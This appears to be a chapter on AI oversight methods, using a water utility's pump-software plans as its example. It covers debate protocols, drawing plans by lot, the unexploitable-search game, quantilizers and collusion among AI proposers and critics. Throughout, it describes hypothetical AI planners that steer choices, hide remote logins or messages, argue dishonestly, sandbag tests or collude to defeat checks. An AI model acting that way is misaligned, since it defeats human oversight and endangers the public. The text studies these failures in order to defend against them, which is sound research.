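A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into *q* intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one subclaim is false, but it would have to locate a factor to say which. Whichever interval it picks, the debater divides that interval into *q* smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. If one interval in ten contains a factor each time, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking an interval that contains a factor in all of the first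 three rounds.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in 2020 that the same thing happens in debates between people. Their debaters argued about physics questions in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers fixed several other problems. For instance, some debaters had made ambiguous statements and decided later what they meant, so the researchers let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

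In their recipe, a debater defending a false answer picks a supporting claim that is about 50% likely to be true, argues that it is true and that it implies the answer, and then defends both statements in the same way. In formal logic, if the false answer is *F* and the supporting claim is *A*, exactly one of "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*" is false. Splitting both again gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and ten levels of splitting give 1,024 claims, still with only one false. A judge who checks one of those at random will almost certainly find it correct.

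Honest arguments can look much the same. The honest side says every step is sound, and its opponent says there must be an error somewhere but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments and already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

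Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that factoring would probably not cause trouble in a real debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that finding a factor is much harder than checking a proof that the quick test works. The critic in the valve example has no such explanation. Its confidence comes from patterns in data, much as a physicist who has solved many similar problems may feel that an argument is going wrong.

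Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can justify trust in arguments that are either small enough that a random search would find a flaw or robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

Debates can avoid this problem by giving up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest side can always win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that humans can judge. For a large change to a program, they would have to write documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

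The utility could ask for this wherever the full argument is short. An argument about what happens when each of Plan A's five components fails might take a few pages, but going through the valve combinations one by one would take 1.1 trillion entries. The proposer could shorten that argument by proving a general rule, such as that opening another valve never makes the surge worse, but only if the rule holds for this network.

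### Prover-estimator debate step by step

*Prover-estimator debate*, the newer protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion but doesn't require the opponent to find the error. One model, the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. If the prover disputes a probability, it has to indicate whether the estimate is too high or too low.

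1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability *p* that it is.
2. The prover says whether *p* is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking into account how the earlier ones came out.
4. Random draws with these probabilities settle each subclaim as true or false, and a fixed rule combines the results into an outcome for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
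5. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue. Its probability becomes the new *p*, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After the last split, the prover again says in which direction *p* is wrong, and the judge decides directly whether the remaining subclaim is true.

Let *a* be 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". In each round the prover receives

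rᵏ × a × (outcome − p),

where *k* is the number of rounds still to come and *r* is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. In the final round, the outcome is the judge's decision. There is also a small reward at the start, r^(d+1), if a random draw with the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

The rewards penalise an estimator whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose the estimator gives the claim about the valves a probability of 0.3. The prover says this is too low and splits the claim into three subclaims that must all be true. If the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. The prover then gains 0.43rᵏ on average. To be consistent, the estimator would have to give each subclaim a probability of about 0.67, and the prover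 could then pick the one for which that figure seemed most wrong.

### Why a hidden error earns the prover little

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. In recursive debate, the opponent would have to guess, but here the estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9.

The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction 0.9 is wrong. If it says "too low" and a judge then checks the subclaim, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, because the subclaim is true. In the tenth case it loses 0.9. Its expected gain is

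0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average score of zero. With *q* subclaims, the estimator is off by only 1/*q* on a true one. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator is off by at most 1/*q*², so the prover has even less to exploit.

But the estimator can't treat the ten subclaims as independent. If it did, all ten would come out true in 35% of draws (0.9¹⁰), which contradicts its estimate that the main claim is false. It has to adjust each subclaim's probability to the results for the earlier subclaims. The first subclaim is false with probability 1/10. If the first comes out true, the second is false with probability 1/9, and so on. If the first nine come out true, the tenth is certainly false, and once one has come out false, the rest are true. Every draw then contains exactly one false subclaim, so the outcome is always 0.

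A steering prover may know where it hid the error. The protocol guards against this by letting the estimator query the prover's own model and use somewhat more computation. The proof shows that the estimator can then produce probabilities that the prover can, on average, barely distinguish from the truth.

The protocol therefore lets the critic's doubt about the valves count against the plan, even though the critic can't name a dangerous combination. To overcome that doubt, the proposer has to show that the critic's probabilities are too low.

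### How fragile an argument is

Honest provers need some protection too, because an estimator could make a true conclusion look unlikely by giving slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. The harm depends on the argument's *stability*. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if the probability of a wrong outcome for the claim is then at most ρε, however the errors coincide. A low ρ means small errors have a small effect. Researchers who combine medical trials check something similar when they leave out one trial at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

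Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out the case of a two-thirds majority, where ρ = 4. The claim's outcome is whatever most of the subclaims indicate, and at least two-thirds of them indicate the right answer. With exactly two-thirds on the right side, at least *q*/6 of those 2*q*/3 subclaims must come out wrong before the majority is lost. If each comes out wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 2*q*ε/3. The chance of reaching *q*/6 is therefore at most

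(2qε/3) / (q/6) = 4ε.

Adding more subclaims doesn't change this value.

A plan whose *q* subtasks must all succeed is much more fragile. The following derivation of its ρ from the definition is not taken from the paper. Suppose all *q* subclaims are true, but the estimator assigns probability ε to each of *q* separate situations. Only subclaim 1 is false in the first, only subclaim 2 in the second, and so on. Each subclaim's probability is then off by just ε, but the plan fails in all *q* situations, so its estimated probability of failure is *q*ε. No estimator can do worse, because the plan fails only if at least one subclaim fails, and the probabilities of the separate failures add up to at most *q*ε. So ρ = *q*, which would be 5 for Plan A's five specifications.

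The same reasoning shows how redundancy helps. If the software needs all three sensors to work, ρ is 3. If it needs any two of the three, it fails only when at least two sensors fail, so the probability of failure is at most 3ε/2 and ρ falls to 1.5. For the surge, the proposer could add relief valves that open at high pressure, so that a dangerous combination would do damage only if the valves also failed. Such a plan is safer and easier for the proposer to defend in a debate.

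### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts, *completeness* and *soundness*. This section follows the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the earlier one. Both parts concern a large collection of questions on which the models train, with *r* = 1/ρ.

Completeness protects an honest prover. If the decomposition is ρ-stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, its expected reward is at least

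1/ρ^(d+1),

no matter what the estimator does or how much computation it uses. If each of the two conditions fails on at most a share γ of the questions, the guarantee still holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.

Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator can keep its average reward below

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

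where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is always wrong earns less than η. This holds even if the prover chooses a fragile decomposition or one whose subclaims nobody can answer. Stability is therefore needed to accept good arguments, but not to resist bad ones.

A small example shows why the rewards have to grow from round to round. Suppose ρ = 4, the debate has one round of splitting, and the main claim is true. The estimator falsely gives it a probability of 0.6. This error of 0.4 saves the estimator 0.4/16 = 0.025 of the starting reward. It can then justify the 0.6 with errors of only 0.1 in the subclaims, because stability allows the error to grow fourfold. The first round reveals no inconsistency. In the final round the judge finds the chosen subclaim true, and the estimator loses 0.1. Overall it loses 0.075 by lying. If every round had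 counted equally, it would have saved 0.4 at the start and lost only 0.1 at the end.

The drawback is that the guaranteed reward shrinks quickly with depth. The computation that the estimator may need also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. The bound on it is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question. The exponential factor arises because the estimator keeps a probability for each of the 2^*q* ways in which the subclaims can come out. The table shows both effects for plans in which every subtask must succeed, so that ρ = *q*.

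| Subclaims per round (q) | Guaranteed reward, d = 1 | Guaranteed reward, d = 3 | Factor q × 2^(3q) in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 128 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/81 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 1/25 | 1/625 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | about 10 billion |

The two effects also multiply. The margin η must be well below the guaranteed reward, or a dishonest prover could earn as much as an honest one. With five subclaims and three rounds, setting η to a tenth of the reward makes 1/η² about 39 million. Multiplying this by 163,840 gives more than six trillion, before the factors for length and depth. The formula is an upper limit on what the estimator needs. A trained model might need far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

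Splitting a claim into fewer parts at a time reduces the overhead. Suppose a claim rests on 64 small claims that must all be true. Splitting in two in each of six rounds gives a guaranteed reward of 1/128 and an overhead factor of 128. Splitting into eight in each of two rounds gives a guaranteed reward of 1/512 and an overhead factor of about 134 million.

But even 1/128 is a weak signal. In ordinary recursive debate, an opponent picking subclaims at random would find a single false claim among the 64 with probability 1/64. For a plan in which everything must succeed, prover-estimator debate offers no stronger signal than random checking. It has an advantage when ρ is much smaller than *q*, as with a large body of evidence decided by majority. With nine subclaims and three rounds, a random search succeeds with probability 1/729, while ρ = 4 guarantees a reward of 1/256. Even in this case,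 the exponential factor in the computation is about 1.2 billion.

The utility might hope to lower ρ by replacing each doubtful subclaim with a vote over several pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that this is safe only if the pieces are sufficiently independent, which the protocol does not check. If ten simulations of the surge used the same wrong figure for pipe stiffness, they would all support the same false answer.

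### What a debate leaves undecided

The theorem shows that the rewards favour correct answers on average, so models trained on many questions should learn to give them. It does not guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. Because the utility has only one waterworks, it could rely on the result only if the models had been trained on many similar claims, and it would have to assume that their good behaviour carries over to this one.

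A low average reward is also ambiguous, because the prover may be defending false claims, true claims with fragile decompositions, or claims whose subclaims it can't answer. The utility should score the argument as unproven in all three cases, but the plan is flawed only in the first.

Even measuring an honest prover's average reward could take many debates. With five subclaims and three rounds, that average might be only 1/625 per debate. If rewards varied between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the utility would need about 15,600 debates to reduce the standard error to half that average.

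All of this assumes the judge is reliable in the final round. Geoffrey Irving warns that systematic human bias can make the scheme fail even if the debate works as intended. His example is people who want to believe that a new safety method will succeed. The utility's engineers could have a similar bias. If they all treat the sensor reading as the real pressure, a debate about Plan A may end with the subclaim "the reading shows a safe pressure", and they will accept it. Where possible, the last step should be a measurement, such as a reading from a separate gauge.

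Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with their protocol, and the debates between language models described earlier followed different rules. They suggest giving the prover and the estimator separate roles, having the estimator state explicit probabilities, and training the estimator for several updates per prover update so that it can adapt to the prover's current strategy. A useful test would include plans in which the experimenters had planted a dangerous valve combination that neither model could find.

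When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The calculation for plans whose parts must all succeed supports her caution. The protocol helps least with such plans, and many engineering plans have this form, at least in part.

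Debate can also show that several plans are good without settling which to use. An honest prover could defend the claim that a plan's subtasks suffice for both a revised Plan A and a revised Plan C. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can find the best of many options if the judge can rank any two of them, but the utility may have no such ranking. One plan might use less electricity and the other might be easier to repair. A steering planner could therefore choose whichever plan served its hidden aim and win the debate about it honestly.

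## Choosing among acceptable plans by lot

Suppose four plans for the pumps have survived screening and criticism. Each should keep the pressure safe, and they differ mainly in details such as which company's valves the utility buys and how engineers log in to the controls. If a model picks the winner, it can base its choice on something nobody has checked. The utility can avoid this by drawing lots.

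### Influence measured in bits

Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (May 2025). They formalize it with a task *x*, an answer *y* and a reward R(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for how good the answer looks. Even a good model usually can't find the best possible answer, so they require only that its average reward be within a small margin ε of what an efficient model can achieve.

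Many answers may meet that standard, and a model can exploit the choice between them to maximise a second, secret reward or to encode a message unrelated to the task, such as one it could misuse later. Pfau and Irving argue that blocking messages would roughly block secret rewards too, because a model that can't control which acceptable answer appears can't steer towards any goal.

Information theory measures such a choice in bits. A planner that picks freely among *N* acceptable plans controls log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among 16 plans carries 4 bits, as much as four yes-or-no answers. Over five such projects, the planner controls 20 bits. With *b* bits of choice, it can make an outcome at most 2ᵇ times as likely as a random choice would. For example, if only one of the 16 plans includes a certain remote login, a random choice would include it one time in 16, while the planner can include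 it every time. Bits don't measure harm, though. If one of two acceptable plans has a hidden fault that would burst a main, the planner needs only one bit of choice to cause the damage.

A commenter on the original post doubted its example of the deceptive research adviser. The commenter argued that advice mentioning what the researchers have overlooked would be rated above advice that doesn't if someone compared them, so a model that leaves this out is underperforming, and better rewards should catch it. According to the reply, better rewards might not catch it if the problem is too hard to explain to a human, or if the harm appears only across many answers that nobody reviews together. Drawing lots is mainly useful in the second case.

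### Two lotteries

In the simpler lottery, each proposer submits one plan and one of the plans is drawn at random. If one of four planners is steering, its plan wins a quarter of the time. If that planner hides a 4-bit message in its plan, and the message's reader knows whose plan won, the planner conveys an average of 1 bit per project instead of 4. But when its plan wins, the utility gets every detail exactly as the planner chose it.

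A draw over the whole acceptable set would remove that freedom too. Let *b* be the share of acceptable plans that contain the remote login, and suppose honest planners include it at the same rate. With a draw among four proposers, the probability that the winning plan contains it is

1/4 + (3/4)b.

With a draw over the whole set, it is just *b*. If *b* is 1/16, the figures are 30% and 6%.

Drawing from the whole set is far harder, because nobody can list it. According to *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a research agenda from May 2025, the number of valid answers to an open-ended request probably grows exponentially with the length of the request. A plan with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has more than a billion versions. The utility can use the screening tests to check whether a plan belongs to the set, but not to produce a random member of it. The utility would also have to decide when two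 plans are the same, since otherwise a plan with a hundred possible wordings would get a hundred entries in the draw.

Even a perfect draw from the acceptable set could make things worse. Honest planners avoid many faults that no test covers because they are trying to build a good waterworks, but a plan drawn at random doesn't benefit from that effort. If the tests are weak, most of the set may be plans that no competent engineer would propose.

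A compromise is to choose some of the details by a separate lot. When the plans differ on a detail but the tests treat the options as interchangeable, as with two equivalent valves, the utility can draw between them whichever plan wins. The utility should find these choices by comparing the plans, because a planner trying to steer the result won't list the choice it is trying to influence. Some choices have to be made together, as when one supplier's valve needs the same supplier's controller. The plan has to pass the tests again after any change.

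### Running the draw

Every plan has to be final before the draw, because otherwise the winning proposer could change its plan after the critics had finished reviewing it. The utility numbers the plans, stores their full text and publishes a short fingerprint of each, so that anyone can later confirm that the winning plan has not changed since it was entered.

The random number should come from a source that no planner can influence or predict. The utility could throw dice in front of witnesses, or announce that it will use a public random number that hasn't been generated yet. A model shouldn't supply the number, because picking it would be another free choice for the model.

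There should also be only one draw. If somebody who favours the steering planner can demand a second draw whenever the first picks another plan, that planner's chance of winning rises from 1/4 to 1 − (3/4)², or 44%. A right to reject the winner has the same effect. If an engineer finds a real fault in the winning plan, the utility should remove the plan and draw again from the rest only after the judge upholds the objection.

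Each independent proposer gets one entry in the lottery. If every plan got its own entry, a proposer that submitted three variants of its plan against three honest plans from others would win half the time. Two proposers built on the same model should share an entry, with a second draw between them if that entry wins. This rule fails if proposers that seem separate are working toward the same aim.

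The draw decides only which plan the utility builds. If the losing plans stay in an archive that other models can read, a message hidden in one of them still reaches those models in full. The utility should therefore restrict access to the archive.

### What a draw protects against

Suppose the utility has five pumping stations and plans the software for each as a separate project. Four proposers each submit a plan for every station. One of them is steering, and its plans include a remote login that would let an outsider stop the pumps. If all its plans reach the draw, the number of stations it wins follows a binomial distribution.

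| Stations where the steering plan wins | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76% |
| At least 2 | 37% |
| At least 3 | 10% |
| At least 4 | 1.6% |
| All 5 | (1/4)⁵ = 0.1% |

If the other stations can supply the town when one stops, the outsider needs several logins to cut off the water, and the draw makes it unlikely that they will get that many. But the draw offers little protection if a single plan can burst a main, because the steering planner will probably win at least once.

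For that kind of harm, drawing afresh each time is worse than picking one planner at random and keeping it for all five stations. With a single pick, the risk of at least one bad plan is the 25% chance of choosing the steering planner, instead of 76%. The steering planner wins an average of 1.25 stations either way, but fresh draws make it less likely to win many stations and more likely to win at least one, so they help only when harm requires many wins.

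Adding proposers would reduce the risk only slowly. To bring the chance of a steering proposer winning at least once in five projects below 10%, the utility would need 48 proposers, with only one of them steering. It would do better to spend the effort on critics, who can remove a dangerous plan before the draw.

A planner can also wait for more draws. If it needs five stations and any five will do, it has a 59% chance of winning at least five in 20 draws. The lottery therefore limits how fast a steering planner accumulates influence, but it prevents the harm only if the opportunities run out or somebody notices the pattern before the planner wins enough stations.

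Pfau and Irving limit their proposal to low-stakes tasks, where no single failure is catastrophic. They note that in high-stakes settings, a guarantee against every vulnerability would probably also deal with exploitable search. A burst main is too serious for the utility to rely on the draw to prevent it.

### What a draw costs

If the utility could measure how good the plans were, it would normally build the best one. If the quality of plans for the same project follows a normal distribution, the best of four independent plans is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, while a plan drawn at random is on average at the mean. The expected loss in quality from drawing by lot rises with the number of plans, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.16 for five.

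Taking the top-ranked of four plans gains 1.03 standard deviations of quality over choosing by lot only if the judge ranks them perfectly. If the correlation between the judge's ranking and true quality is *r*, the gain is 1.03*r*, so with *r* = 0.3 choosing by lot gives up about 0.3 standard deviations. The screening tests and critics have already removed the plans with obvious faults, so the remaining plans may well be hard to rank.

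The utility could also rank the four plans and draw between the top two. With perfect ranking, the chosen plan would on average be 0.37 standard deviations worse than the best one, compared with 1.03 when drawing from all four. But a steering planner that always reaches the top two would win half the draws, so its chance of winning all five stations would be 3.1%, about thirty times as high as before. That is still much lower than if the top-ranked plan always won and the steering planner had learned to please the judge.

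### The game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving propose using a zero-sum game to train a model to randomise over every option its reward leaves open, without anyone having to list the options.

1. Bob sees the task and chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil". He keeps the rule secret from Alice.
2. Alice submits an answer.
3. If the rule doesn't flag her answer, she wins.
4. If the rule flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged answer that scores about as well.

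If there are 16 acceptable plans and the players have unlimited computing power, Bob's best strategy is to pick one plan at random, leave it unflagged and flag the other 15. He can always produce the unflagged plan, so Alice wins only if she submits it. If she submitted some plans less often than others, Bob could leave one of those unflagged. Her best strategy is therefore to choose uniformly at random from all 16.

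Pfau and Irving first aim only to keep the probability of a bad answer at or below one half. This requires the *symmetric solutions assumption*, which holds that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score. The assumption would be true, for instance, if every bad answer were a good answer with a subtle, removable flaw. They conclude that under this assumption at least half of Alice's answers would be good.

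That conclusion needs the stronger assumption that each bad answer has its own good partner. Suppose a clean plan has 15 places where a planner could hide a remote login. Removing the login from any of the 15 flawed plans gives the same clean plan, so the original assumption holds. But 15 of the 16 acceptable plans are bad, so Alice submits a bad one 94% of the time. Pfau and Irving say a fuller analysis would have to define "near". That definition would also have to rule out cases like this.

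### Why simpler kinds of randomness fall short

An *entropy bonus* is an extra reward for varied output. *GFlowNets* are a related method that trains a model to produce each answer with probability proportional to its reward. A perfectly trained GFlowNet couldn't hide a message in its output, but Pfau and Irving expect that training usually can't reach that optimum. A model that falls short of it can earn the bonus through variety that has nothing to do with safety. For example, a planner that randomly picks between two names for each of ten components adds 10 bits of randomness but can still choose the same supplier every time.

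Another standard tool is a random hash function, which turns any text into a string of *k* bits that looks random. The utility could accept only plans whose string is all zeros. With 16 acceptable plans and *k* = 4, about one plan would remain, leaving the planner almost no choice. Raising *k* until the reward drops could also provide an estimate of how many acceptable plans exist.

This becomes impossible for large outputs. Pfau and Irving point out that a model could hide things in the spacing, comments and variable names of hundreds of lines of code, so *k* might have to be in the thousands. Finding a text that passes takes about 2ᵏ attempts, which is a 302-digit number when *k* = 1,000. A small *k* also fails. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a model can keep rewording its favourite answer until the text passes. With *k* = 4, this takes only about 16 attempts.

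The utility would have to hash the choices that matter and ignore the wording. UK AISI considers how to do this an open problem. It also warns that a model could deliberately perform badly while people test how strict the restriction can be, so that they choose one that is too loose.

The game could avoid the wording problem by requiring Bob's rules to be short prompts, such as "the plan relies on one supplier". His rule flags a plan if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of components, so Alice gains nothing by varying the names. If prompts can describe every property that matters for safety, and their length grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with a bonus for varied text. This version of the game would miss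 a property that needs a long description, such as one particular arrangement of 40 valves.

### Whether the game rewards bad plans

One commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved model worse. If Bob has rules that detect harm, he also has their opposites, which flag harmless answers, and he would use these opposites against a model that was always good.

The problem arises even when the acceptable set contains just one good plan and one bad plan. If Alice always submits the good plan, Bob flags it, produces the bad one himself and wins every time. Alice can avoid this only by submitting the bad plan half the time. The commenter saw no way to turn a model that is bad about half the time into one that is almost never bad, and concluded that the proposal would fail.

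The reply's first argument in defence of the game was that real sets of answers are not so evenly split. If nearly all high-scoring answers are good, a model that gives only good answers is already close to choosing uniformly among them, and Bob has little reason to push it towards the bad ones. The commenter answered that this argument relies on the ideal, fully random solution that the restricted set of rules was meant to replace.

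According to a longer reply, most of Bob's possible rules have nothing to do with safety. He would mostly flag harmless habits in a good Alice, such as always drawing on the same paper. If Alice were steering, he would choose rules that catch her favourite kind of answer, forcing her to spread her choices over many hidden aims and making it hard for her to serve the same aim from one task to the next. By the reply's own account, making every kind of harm rare would take much stronger assumptions, which probably do not hold for backdoors in code.

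With that concession, the game gives much the same protection as a draw among proposers. It might stop a planner from putting the same login into all five stations, but it can't reliably keep a login out of any given station. The two-plan example also shows that the acceptable set should contain few bad plans before anyone trains a model to spread its choices over it. If the utility uses the game at all, it should restrict Bob's rules to choices that engineers consider equally safe.

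### Staying close to what people would do

The same commenter preferred training the AI to stay close to human behaviour. At various points in the AI's work, a person takes over and continues as effectively and safely as possible. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and the AI loses reward whenever its choices diverge from the imitator's.

The usual measure of drift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each choice the AI makes, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI was than the imitator to make that choice, then averages the results. If people would write each of 16 plans equally often and the AI always writes the same one, the divergence is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Limiting the divergence therefore limits the same kind of influence as a draw does. Unlike a draw over the whole acceptable set, it also steers the AI away from plans that no person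 would write, which the commenter expects to include many harmful ones.

The reply pointed out that this method limits the AI to roughly human ability and requires people to keep supplying new examples during training. Pfau and Irving are considering AI research so advanced that they don't want to assume capable people are cheaply available. That assumption is more reasonable for a waterworks, because engineers have designed pump controls for decades. But a steering planner could still choose a familiar design for a hidden reason. For example, if one human plan in 16 has a remote login, always including one adds only 4 bits of divergence.

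### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, from a 2016 paper, combine human-like choices with some selection for quality. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that human engineers would write, ranks the plans by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. It imitates the engineers when *q* = 1 and comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan as *q* approaches 0.

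MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the guarantee. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution. The proof is short. Let D(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a share *q* can raise any plan's probability by a factor of at most 1/*q*, so Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, it follows that

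Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

If one in a thousand engineers' plans contains a fault that bursts a main, at most one in a hundred of the quantilizer's plans will, even if nobody knows what the fault is. A planner that always took the top-scoring plan could pick a faulty one every time. Taylor also showed that no other method gets a higher expected score while keeping the same limit on every possible kind of harm.

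Drawing between the top two of four plans is a small quantilizer with *q* = 1/2. The steering planner supplies a quarter of the base distribution, so the bound correctly limits its plan's chance of being drawn to one half. With *q* = 1/4 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Quantilizing protects the utility only if bad plans are rare in the base distribution, which they aren't when one planner in four is steering.

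MIRI notes that repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose one human plan in 20 has a remote login. The chance that all five stations have one is about one in 3.2 million. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 plans each station separately, it can raise the login's probability to one half per station, and to about 3% for all five. The bound on the increase is a factor of 10⁵ for the whole series, compared with 10 for a single station. Ranking complete sets of five plans and drawing once from the top 10% would keep the factor at 10, but the utility would have to plan all the stations at once.

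*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. It divides the true value of an action into a stated reward and an unstated remainder. If the remainder can only lower the value, and lowers it by at most *k* on average for the human demonstrators, then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average stated reward minus *k*/*q*.

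The guarantee holds as long as there is a limit on how much value unstated considerations can add. Without a limit, the human average may look fine because large gains offset large losses, while a quantilizer might keep the losses and discard the gains. For the utility, this means the stated goal shouldn't omit anything that could make a plan enormously better than it looks.

### What experiments have tested

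Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and ordinary reward maximisation in three simple environments where the stated reward differed from the real aim. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. A pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

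The maximisers exploited all three rewards and did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time. With the hopping robot, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation, but with the car and the pinball game the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for the pinball game, and only for an exact quantilizer. The trained quantilizers approximated an exact one from limited samples, which for pinball were 380 recorded games.

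These agents were too simple to hide a message or to pursue one aim across several tasks, so the results are little evidence about exploitable search. The comments on *Unexploitable search* link to some early experiments. But in August 2025, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still listed tests of GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and diversity games among the questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work. No title in Pfau's list of forum posts up to June 2026 suggests a follow-up on the game.

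One reply in the comments describes a test of the method. Researchers would first train a model on code with security flaws until it wrote such code itself, and then train it further in the game. The reply's writer would be fairly confident that the method works if the rate of flaws fell back to normal in a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of flawed examples.

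## Collusion between proposers, critics and judges

*Collusion* means that models act together to defeat the purpose of a check, either by communicating or by each predicting what the others will do. If only one of four planners tries to steer the outcome, a random draw among their plans picks its plan a quarter of the time. But if all four aim to put the same remote login in the pump software, every plan contains it and the draw offers no protection. A critic with the same aim can leave the login out of its critique.

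### Three explanations for the same plans

Suppose four proposers submit sealed plans, and none includes a check for false sensor readings. They may all have overlooked the problem. Each may have deliberately left the check out without communicating, predicting that the others would too. Or they may have exchanged messages and agreed to omit it. The plans look the same in all three cases, but each cause defeats a different part of the procedure.

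| Cause | What happens | Step it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | No planner thinks of a stuck sensor | Comparing and pooling, because no plan contains the missing precaution |
| Tacit coordination | Each planner expects the others to make a certain choice and makes it too | Sealing and the draw, because every entry has the same fault without any message |
| Communication | A proposer and a critic agree that the critic will overlook a fault | Criticism and debate, because the critic no longer opposes the plan |

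Planners that coordinate without communicating can only converge on choices that all of them can predict. With a private channel, they can also agree on arbitrary details, trade favours across projects and decide in advance which objections a critic will drop.

The utility can look for the cause by changing the planners' circumstances on practice projects. If a planner omits the precaution just as often when it believes it is working alone, the cause is probably a blind spot or an aim of its own. Tacit coordination is more likely if the omission becomes more common when the planner learns that similar models are taking part. If the omission becomes rarer when engineers cut every connection between the planners, the planners were probably communicating. A planner that recognises the test can hide all these differences.

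### Drexler's case for large, varied panels

Many AI safety researchers have doubted that untrusted AI systems can check one another, because the systems might collude against their users. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that such collusion is fragile and designers can easily prevent it. Each added system must also go along with the scheme, and systems with different knowledge and roles have less reason to. A group of systems could then give trustworthy answers even if people couldn't trust any single member.

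Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, applies this to plans. Models compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose among them with advice from other competing models. It lists six conditions that make collusion harder, and the water utility's panel meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | How far the panel meets it |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Poorly, with three to five proposers, a few critics and one judge |
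| A single defector can ruin the scheme | Well for a flaw that anyone can demonstrate, poorly for one that only a specialist would recognise |
| Different histories, knowledge and goals | Partly, since models from different developers still share many mistakes |
| Few channels between participants | Well, if the separate sessions really are separate |
| Single decisions that others can't observe | Well for one project, less well for five pumping stations in a row |
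| No common knowledge of the situation | Partly, since planners needn't know who else takes part but may have read about the procedure |

Drexler also considers the worst case, in which every system is far more intelligent than people and infers from very little evidence that others like it exist. He argues that such systems would also infer that the panel includes systems unlike themselves, some rewarded for exposing deception, and would conclude that colluding is too risky. He agrees with Paul Christiano that the case for inevitable collusion depends on assumptions that nobody has spelled out.

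### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagines 20 systems much more intelligent than their overseers that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He considers it hubris to think the overseers could make them betray one another anyway. Each system could predict how the others would reason, and choose to cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

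The systems can collude without sharing a goal. Suppose two proposers each want a different hidden feature in the pump software. Each values getting its own feature at 1, and getting the other's feature or none at 0. If both keep quiet about the other's plan, a random draw between the plans gives each an average of ½. If both expose each other, the utility rejects both plans and each gets 0, so both prefer mutual silence to mutual exposure. If each instead counted the other's success as a loss of 1, mutual silence would be worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0, no better than mutual exposure.

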